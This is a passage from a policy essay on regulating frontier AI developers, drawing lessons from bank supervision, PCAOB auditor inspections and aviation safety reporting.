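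Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) proposed an exemption covering both cases as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill for 2027. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July, would let private organisations exchange information or help each other in good faith to reduce serious AI security risks. Those risks include loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, theft by certain foreign governments and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The exemption could also protect IVOs that compared findings, though their confidentiality agreements with developers would still apply.

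Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. In court they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The amendment says the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat this for agreed delays. Two cloud companies might, for example, refuse to host a competitor's model and claim they did so for safety reasons. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them, but companies wouldn't have to wait for approval before starting.

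The amendment would exempt the notices from FOIA, and it cites 552(b)(3), which the FRONTIER Act does not. The public might therefore never learn that companies had agreed to hold back a model. The amendment also would not make the government share its own information.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", so senators could call it up later. They had no chance to do so because a motion to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk reports that Democrats opposed the motion and that Chuck Schumer, their leader, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's cost. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. They could add the amendment's text, but they may be reluctant to include an antitrust exemption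 that neither chamber has debated.

### The White House's undisclosed tests

In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He also called for a testing framework by 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

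Officials planned to brief companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before then. Axios reported that day that the framework would stay secret, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a test's results or disclose that the test took place.

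Brad Carson of ARI compared the framework with bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know how the regulator defines a violation. In a statement published in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, he argued that rules can't restrain AI companies unless outsiders can read them. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay in Homeland Security Newswire, adds that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism, whether officials approve a model or object to it. The essay accepts that some test details could help attackers, but argues that there is no reason to hide which models the framework covers or what criteria they must meet. Companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer for a test without knowing what it involves.

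The administration has said little in its defence. It wouldn't tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the framework, and it didn't answer CBS News' repeated requests for comment. It may want to keep attackers from learning what the tests look for. That would justify withholding test questions and known weaknesses, but not every definition and threshold. Secrecy also can't stop developers from preparing their models for the tests if those developers receive the framework.

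The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under FOIA and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Even if a FOIA exemption allows the office to withhold them, that doesn't make it wise to do so.

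The July bill would require the Under Secretary to publish proposed minimum requirements for safety frameworks and IVO assessments and invite comments before adopting them. Test questions could stay secret. The bill requires less disclosure for emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce must apply any published methods before finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but doesn't have to publish any. An IVO might therefore have to decide when to refer a model to the Secretary without knowing how the Secretary defines such a risk.

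The bill wouldn't end the White House's voluntary tests. But if a model failed one, the government would now have to use the bill's procedure for emergency orders to block it as an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Auditing without the criteria or a clearance

An auditor who hasn't seen the government's criteria can still check whether a company follows its own framework. The auditor can also set its own thresholds, publish them and explain its choices. But a model might then pass the audit and fail the government's test, or the reverse, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the audit and the test had measured the same thing. An auditor should give little weight to a company's statement that the government has tested its model. Sam Altman told Axios that the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model was "productive", which could describe a review that found nothing wrong or one that found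 a serious flaw.

The auditor could ask the developer for the government's results. An IVO's right of access under the July bill might cover them, but the bill doesn't say whether that right would override the developer's promise of secrecy to the White House. If the results were classified, the developer couldn't lawfully show them to someone without a clearance.

An auditor without a clearance is most limited on nuclear weapons, where much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer is secret. The auditor could search public sources and flag any answer that goes beyond them, which would be useful because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". But the auditor couldn't tell whether a flagged answer was a real design secret or nonsense. Specialists at a national laboratory could grade the answers and return only the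 grades, as long as the auditor had a secure way to send them the answers.

The government can also turn secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances can use. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that it could be shared safely. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Auditors could use a similar list to decide what to test for, but not to judge how dangerous a particular answer was.

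If none of this is possible, an auditor should state in its report which questions it couldn't judge, as the July bill would require of IVOs.

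## What does financial supervision show?

Federal examiners have read banks' private records since 1863, so the United States has long experience of supervising companies in confidence. In company auditing, by contrast, private firms check a client's accounts and a public body inspects those firms. The Under Secretary's staff under the July bill would be much like bank examiners, while an IVO is closer to a company auditor.

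### What banks may not reveal

Confidential supervisory information is what a bank regulator learns or writes when examining a bank. It includes examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions and the bank's own documents about supervisory matters, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. A bank generally needs its regulator's permission to show these documents to an outsider. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, requires a written request showing good cause and takes up to 20 working days to answer.

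This secrecy is mainly meant to prevent bank runs. A bank lends or invests most of what its customers deposit, so it can't repay them all at once. If a regulator announced that a bank was weak, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and make the bank fail over a problem it could have fixed. AI developers have no depositors. A developer might lose some customers if people learned that its biological-weapons filter failed 30 times in 100, but it would hardly collapse within days. The secrecy of bank examinations is therefore a weak argument for hiding an auditor's overall judgement of a developer. The July bill is right to make developers publish a redacted version of each regular IVO report, although a bank is forbidden to do the same with its examination report.

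Bank regulators now want looser rules on sharing confidential information. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) describes proposals from the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, on which comments closed on 5 October. Banks could share confidential information with certain service providers and possible merger partners, among others, without asking the regulator first. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the FDIC could sue to enforce its version of the agreement even though it hadn't signed it. The Under Secretary could use the same kind of agreement for an IVO's subcontractors. If a subcontractor leaked an annex, the government could then sue even if the developer preferred to avoid the publicity.

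Criminal law also covers some private bank examiners. *18 USC 1906*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, makes it a crime for an examiner, "public or private", to improperly disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for its loans. The offence is narrow, but Congress could write a similar one for IVO staff, whom the Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't cover.

Regulators have tightened security while loosening the sharing rules. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July, the year after the Comptroller's email breach, regulators said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, for instance by reviewing it on site. They also promised to notify banks of a data compromise within 72 hours, a deadline the FRONTIER Act could copy.

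### Showing an examiner the lawyer's memo

A bank examiner might ask to read a memo by the bank's lawyer on whether some of its loans were illegal. In most industries, showing such a memo to the government would waive privilege "as to the world at large", in the words of a 2012 appeals ruling cited by the law firm K&L Gates.

Congress removed that risk for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who submits information to a bank supervisor keeps any privilege they could claim against others, so a shareholder who later sued the bank still couldn't obtain the memo. The clause doesn't preserve the privilege against the supervisor, so the bank has to trust the agency with the contents. A companion section lets a banking agency pass the memo to another federal agency without waiving any applicable privilege, as Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains. JD Supra's *What's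 Privilege Got to Do With It* adds that bank regulators can interview a bank's lawyers in full, while privilege usually limits what those lawyers can tell securities regulators or prosecutors.

The FRONTIER Act would need a broader clause, because a developer would show many of its documents to private auditors. Giving privileged documents to an auditor can forfeit the privilege, even when the auditor works for the government. MIT learned this in the 1990s, when the tax authorities asked for privileged documents it had given to a Defense Department audit agency that reviewed its contracts. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* quotes the appeals court's finding that the disclosure "resulted from its own voluntary choice", even if MIT made that choice when it became a defence contractor. A court might reason the same way about a developer that chose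 its own IVO. The clause should therefore name compliance auditors and IVOs as well as the Under Secretary, and cover copies passed on to the Attorney General or a state.

Bank supervisors also have the bank examination privilege, which lets them withhold their opinions and recommendations from people who are suing a bank. It doesn't cover facts, and a judge can set it aside for good cause, for example if the case is serious and no other evidence exists. Courts developed it so that examiners and bankers could speak frankly. In a lawsuit over the failed filter, a similar privilege would protect an email in which an official called the developer's excuse weak, but not facts such as the 30 failures. It probably wouldn't cover the IVO's report, since an IVO isn't an agency.

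### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners had all of this access to Silicon Valley Bank, and it still failed in March 2023. The bank served technology start-ups and grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Many of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so those customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

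The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. In a review published seven weeks after the bank failed, it counted 54 supervisory findings since 2019, each a formal notice of a weakness that the bank had to fix. At the time of the failure, 31 were still open, the oldest from June 2019. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that number was triple the average for similar banks. The table shows the main steps the Federal Reserve recorded.

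| Date | What supervisors did | Time before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no finding | About 2 to 3 years |
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who leave | 16 months |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
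| 17 August 2022 | Lowered the bank's ratings | Nearly 7 months |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued the first finding on interest-rate risk | Nearly 4 months |
| 1 December 2022 | Told senior Fed officials that clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year | 3 months |

The examiners had considered lowering the bank's governance rating in autumn 2021, but they and their superiors decided they lacked enough evidence, partly because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They lowered the rating nine months later. This should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, in which a bank commits to fixing specific problems. Several offices had to approve the text, and it was still a draft when the bank failed.

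The number of findings may also have obscured the important ones. Only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while about half concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the examiners had looked at the wrong things and did not need tougher rules. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the bank's quarterly regulatory reports already showed its bond losses, and that none of the examiners' messages addressed the true danger of its funding. He is partly right, since the examiners did criticise the bank's liquidity but focused mostly on its planning and stress tests.

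IVOs could repeat this mistake, because listing every weakness would help them keep their licences. An IVO report with 60 recommendations might mention the failed filter on page 40, after complaints about training records. The Under Secretary could require each report to open with any weakness that could by itself lead to a catastrophe, and to say how long it has gone unfixed.

### Why did the supervisors wait?

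The 2023 review attributed the delay partly to policy. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and Fed staff told the reviewers that they then felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. But Fed employees wrote the review in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that a longer review could lead to different conclusions.

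Michelle Bowman, who now heads the Fed's supervision, commissioned a second review from a consultancy, Starling. She announced the first results on 18 September (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022 (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026). It blamed the delay in acting on a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and on confusion about who could decide. It rejected the claim that the 2018 changes, or any directive from Bowman's predecessor Randal Quarles, had caused the delay.

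Quarles has done work for Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already asked the Fed's inspector general to look into the review. The Fed has not released the full report, so outsiders can't test Starling's reasoning about the 2018 changes. But both reviews found that supervisors had identified serious problems and did too little about them.

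GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found a more practical cause in the Fed's procedures, which often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from a finding to an enforcement action. GAO recommended adding such criteria, but in August 2026 Fed staff said they were still evaluating the procedures. Bowman has introduced monthly reports that let examiners take concerns directly to senior supervisors, and EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) describes a wider restructuring. These changes may help examiners' concerns be heard, but they don't require anyone to act on them.

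One part of banking law, called prompt corrective action, requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. GAO has reported since the 1990s that these steps often come too late, because capital tends to fall only after other things have gone wrong. It wants Congress to add earlier triggers, such as poor management or concentrated risks. As of February 2026, Congress hadn't done so.

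The July bill has a worse version of the same defect, because its emergency power covers only a present or impending catastrophic risk. An earlier trigger could depend on how long a problem has lasted. If an IVO reported the failed filter in September and found it still unfixed in March, the Under Secretary would have 30 days either to order a correction or to tell a congressional committee in writing why none was needed. Congress would have to give the Under Secretary the power to order the correction.

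A fixed deadline could push officials to order a hasty repair, but the option of a written explanation leaves room for judgement. Together, they also demand more than the FDIC did in 2023, when it told examiners only to "consider" stronger action on repeated problems. GAO doubted that such a rule would have changed the outcome at Signature Bank, which failed the same week as Silicon Valley Bank. GAO reported that the two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

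Size thresholds made the delay worse. The Fed began supervising Silicon Valley Bank more strictly in 2021, after the bank's assets passed $100 billion, and only then assembled a new team. In December 2022 the team still had 15 people instead of the planned 20. The FRONTIER Act would measure developers' spending over 36 months, so a company whose spending tripled in a year could train a far more dangerous model before it needed an IVO. Requiring developers to arrange for an IVO once they reached half the threshold would shorten the delay.

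### What came out after the failure

*TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (Saphir, 2023) reports that supervisors' criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank stayed confidential until the bank failed. Investors could read about the bond losses in the bank's own filings, but they couldn't see that examiners considered its management deficient. Even Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, first heard about the bank's interest-rate risk in February 2023, a few weeks before it failed.

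The Fed's internal checks didn't catch the problem either. Every year from 2019 to 2022, staff in Washington gave the San Francisco office that supervised the bank a grade of "Strong" or "Effective". The same staff took part in decisions about the bank, so they were partly grading their own work. An Under Secretary who had approved an IVO's methods would be in a similar position when judging whether the IVO had missed something.

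Congress learned most of this from hearings in late March and from the April review, for which the Fed released documents it would normally have kept secret. Without such material, outsiders find it hard to judge whether supervisors erred, according to *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* (2023) by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. The service suggests publishing regular totals of open findings and how long they have stayed open. A law that Congress repealed in 1996 required yearly reports on supervisory and enforcement actions.

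Reporting how long findings have gone unfixed would be more useful than the FRONTIER Act's yearly summary of incidents. A committee could learn, for example, that three serious weaknesses had gone unfixed for more than six months. That would give it a reason to ask questions without telling an attacker where to look. There are so few companies that journalists might guess which one was slow, but that would embarrass the developer more than it would endanger anyone.

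Banking law also delays some disclosures instead of keeping the information secret permanently. When the Fed makes emergency loans, it must give congressional committees the recipients' names within seven days, and publish the names and loan terms one year after the lending programme ends. Congress could treat the redactions in an AI emergency order the same way, except for details that would still help an attacker.

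When a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must review the failure and publish a version of the review. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve OIG (2023) found that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising interest rates would affect the bank's bonds. The FRONTIER Act could require a similar review whenever a critical safety incident follows a weakness that an IVO had already reported.

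### Who inspects the auditors?

In 2001 and 2002 the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed after accounting frauds that their auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to stop. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees.

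Each year, the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They also check the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff and reviews their work. The Under Secretary could make regular inspections a condition of an IVO's licence, which would come close to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want.

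An inspection report has a public part, which describes faulty audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the audit firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. If it doesn't, the PCAOB can publish them, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems in time. The public may wait much longer than a year, though. The PCAOB criticised Deloitte's controls in a report of May 2008 and published those criticisms only in October 2011.

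This rule would work for an IVO's own failings, such as poorly trained testers, but would need changing for a developer's. Publishing an accounting firm's unfixed defect mainly harms the firm's reputation, whereas publishing an unfixed way around a filter would help attackers. A developer that missed its deadline could instead be required to disclose that the IVO had found a serious weakness, the date of the finding, and that the weakness remained. Twelve months is also too long for a company that may replace its model several times in a year.

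The PCAOB's files have stronger protection than the July bill would provide. Inspection documents are exempt from FOIA when federal agencies hold them, and people suing a company or its auditor can't obtain them from the PCAOB. Plaintiffs can still ask an accounting firm for its ordinary working papers, because those don't become secret when inspectors read them.

The SEC is entitled to see the files. The PCAOB may also share them with the U.S. Attorney General, certain federal regulators, state licensing bodies, foreign audit regulators, and state attorneys general conducting criminal investigations. The same statute requires federal and state recipients to keep the files confidential. The July bill would send reports to states without overriding their public records laws, and adding a similar confidentiality duty would close much of that gap.

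Congress isn't on the list of recipients, an omission the FRONTIER Act's drafters should not copy. A better model is the law protecting confidential information that American bank regulators receive from foreign ones. As PolicyRisk explains, that protection doesn't apply when an authorised congressional committee asks for the information.

The House voted in May 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill. The SEC then removed the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams. In early 2026 the PCAOB had a new chairman, the former Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis, and a budget of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before. An equivalent body for AI would be just as vulnerable if one agency controlled both its budget and its leadership.

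### When an auditor must go over the client's head

Company auditors have had a duty to report some illegal acts since 1995, when Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. It works in stages:

1. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not taken proper action, and the auditor expects to resign or qualify its opinion as a result, it reports to the full board.
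3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

An IVO's duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours is simpler, because the referral doesn't go through the developer's board. That makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for a board to act could lead to deaths. But the duty applies only in emergencies, so it doesn't extend to past misconduct that the company has failed to correct, which Section 10A covers.

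Section 10A would suit compliance auditors better, since the July bill gives them no duty to warn anyone. Under a similar rule, an auditor who discovered an unreported theft of model weights would have to tell the developer's board. If the auditor did so on Monday and the board hadn't shown by Tuesday evening that it had notified the Under Secretary, the auditor would have to notify the Under Secretary on Wednesday. The developer would have a chance to correct its mistake first, and no confidentiality agreement could stop the auditor's warning.

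Congress would have to set a lower threshold for auditors' reports than the one in Section 10A, under which auditors have rarely reported. GAO counted about 30 reports to the SEC between 1996 and the spring of 2003, a period that included the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Some companies may have corrected their conduct before a report was required, which would be a success. But an auditor must reach several unwelcome conclusions about a paying client before the duty applies, and it has a reason to hesitate at each one. If a model is stolen, the theft and the company's failure to report it should be enough to require a report from the auditor.

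Section 10A also shows how to protect auditors without excusing bad work. Investors can't sue an auditor over what it says in a Section 10A report, but they can still sue over a negligent or fraudulent audit where other law allows it. The July bill would instead protect an IVO's whole assessment, even if it missed an obvious danger.

### How KPMG obtained its inspector's plans

Secrecy rules usually protect the company under inspection, but in one case KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential information belonging to its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspections official, who brought confidential documents with him and told his new superiors which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to examine.

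Another former PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG later that year. She obtained further lists from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to review the selected audits and improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner received advance warning of an inspection and reported it. KPMG then told the regulators and dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice.

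In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, in a settlement that also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams. In the case over the inspection lists, prosecutors charged six people with offences including wire fraud, on the theory that the lists were the PCAOB's property. That approach has become much harder since 2022, when the federal appeals court in New York held, in a case about leaked Medicare plans, that an agency's confidential plans for a regulation are not property under the fraud laws.

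A developer would have a similar motive to learn what an IVO planned to test, or which finding the Under Secretary planned to check again. Confidentiality clauses in the July bill mostly protect developers' secrets, so Congress should make leaking inspection plans a specific crime. A cooling-off period would have kept Sweet and Holder from going straight to KPMG, but it would not have stopped Wada, who never left the PCAOB. Choosing the sample late would do more, because if an IVO picked records at random on the morning of a visit, nobody could leak the list the week before.

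### Where the comparison fails

An accounting auditor and a PCAOB inspector can usually agree on whether a company recorded a sale in the right year, because detailed accounting standards specify when to record it. An IVO would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, for which no standard exists. Inspectors could check whether the IVO had read the logs and run its tests properly, but they couldn't say with the same confidence that its conclusion was wrong. Revoking its licence for a poor judgement would therefore be much harder to defend in court.

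Bank supervisors also have decades of losses to learn from. About 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014 alone, which lets regulators estimate how much capital a bank needs to survive a recession. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the July bill defines, so an official who reads that a filter fails 30 times in 100 can't use past disasters to judge whether 5 failures would be safe. Loss data didn't prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, whose own models predicted higher earnings from rising rates while it was losing money, but its examiners could at least see that the models were wrong.

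The number of companies also affects how well supervision works. The FDIC insures more than 4,000 banks, so examiners can compare a bank with its peers, and the PCAOB can describe a bad audit without identifying the client. There are only about five very large AI developers, so averages would be less informative and anonymous findings would be easier to trace to a company. The big accounting firms are a closer comparison because there are so few of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained, and many observers believe that fear of losing another helped persuade prosecutors not to take KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters in 2005. The Under Secretary might be just as reluctant to close an IVO if there were only two or three.

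Banking also has a way to limit the damage when supervisors fail. The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank within days of its collapse, and other banks later paid a special charge to cover the cost. No insurance fund could recover stolen model weights or undo an epidemic, so an AI regulator that waited 16 months for more evidence might act too late.

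## What do aviation and nuclear safety show?

Airlines and nuclear power plants seldom have serious accidents, so the people who keep them safe learn mostly from small failures and near misses. Aviation has had a protected channel for reporting these voluntarily for 50 years. The July bill would not require AI developers to report most near misses, and it provides no such channel for the rest. Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues mention one in Trahan's revision.

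### Reporting a mistake to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

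The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA to run it because it recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

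1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the details.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
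5. Staff remove anything else that identifies people, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. It can still act if it learns of a violation in another way, for example from radar, but a reporter who has a receipt for the report avoids a fine or a suspended licence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for this protection. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

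NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. It also sends both kinds of report to the FAA, and it leaves the names in. The promise of confidentiality therefore covers mistakes that people might otherwise hide, while reports of the most serious events go to investigators.

### What the reports have changed

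NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total. AIN (2025) put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 warnings, or about one for every 250 reports.

These numbers show how willing people are to report, but they are weak evidence of how safe flying is. When violations reported through the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme fell in 2025, the foundation cautioned that employees might just be reporting fewer of them.

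The best evidence that the NASA system works comes from small repairs that can be traced to a NASA warning and the report behind it. In 2023, after NASA passed on a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. Another warning led an FAA office to arrange to have two charts corrected because they showed conflicting information about a holding pattern.

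NASA also credits the system with contributing to much larger changes, such as teamwork training for crews and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. The system plausibly did contribute, but accident investigations and other research also supported these changes, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The system also has no power to order repairs.

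### Pooling the airlines' data

Flight recorders capture every approach, including those with problems that nobody noticed and reported. Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have combined recorder data with employees' reports, radar tracks and weather records in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2021) says the programme faced considerable challenges. It began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators of all kinds, according to its website, ASIAS.

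The airlines share their data with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, rather than with the FAA. MITRE holds the data with the identities removed. Each airline can compare its record with an anonymous average, and analysts look for hazards that no single airline would see. At Denver, for example, planes approaching two parallel runways were setting off each other's collision warnings. The pooled data helped persuade the FAA and the industry to angle one of the approaches slightly away from the other in 2022, after about a decade of work on the problem.

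49 U.S.C. 40123, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, bars the FAA from disclosing safety or security information that someone provided voluntarily if the head of the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security duties.

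Congress strengthened the section in 2024 in two ways that the FRONTIER Act's drafters could copy. It extended the ban, which already covered other agencies, to any third party that receives the information from the FAA. It also cited the paragraph of FOIA that the July bill's exemption does not cite.

Protection of this kind can also shelter a company that discloses a problem but doesn't fix it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes, then kept flying them for days while an FAA supervisor knowingly allowed it. Since 2012 Congress has required FAA inspectors to verify that an airline is fixing the underlying cause of a violation it discloses, and to check that the same cause has not come up before. A supervisor must then review the case. An AI developer that voluntarily reports a near miss should face the same checks before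 it escapes a penalty.

### Years of warnings near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Aviation already had the NASA system, the data pool and several other databases, and many of them contained signs of the danger. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) describes what the NTSB found in those databases.

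| What the source counted near the airport | Average |
|---|---|
| Reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Automatic instructions to pilots to avoid a collision | 15 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

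Aviation had no standard definition of a close encounter. Depending on the definition, there were about 6 a month or nearly 400. Many of the organisations involved did not know what data existed, and the Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport.

According to the Washington Examiner, Price told the NTSB's board that the FAA had mostly reviewed the events one at a time, asking whether someone had broken a rule. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes a contractor who audited the control tower and told its manager that he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes. The FAA did not recognise the results of such audits as signs of a wider problem.

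The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review the available data in the probable cause and lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The NTSB asked the FAA to write an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of such encounters.

The July bill could repeat this failure. The Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer, but could comply by reading each one, deciding whether the developer had met its duties and closing the file. Requiring the office to compare new reports with old ones, and with the IVOs' findings, would make someone responsible for noticing trends.

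### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led a piece of flight-control software, known as MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. It and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that important information had failed to reach the people at the FAA who needed it:

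- **A slow reaction.** In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.
- **A stronger system.** In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that it worked at lower speeds and could move the plane's horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.
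- **A missing alert.** Boeing discovered in 2017 that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes. It told the FAA only after the first crash.

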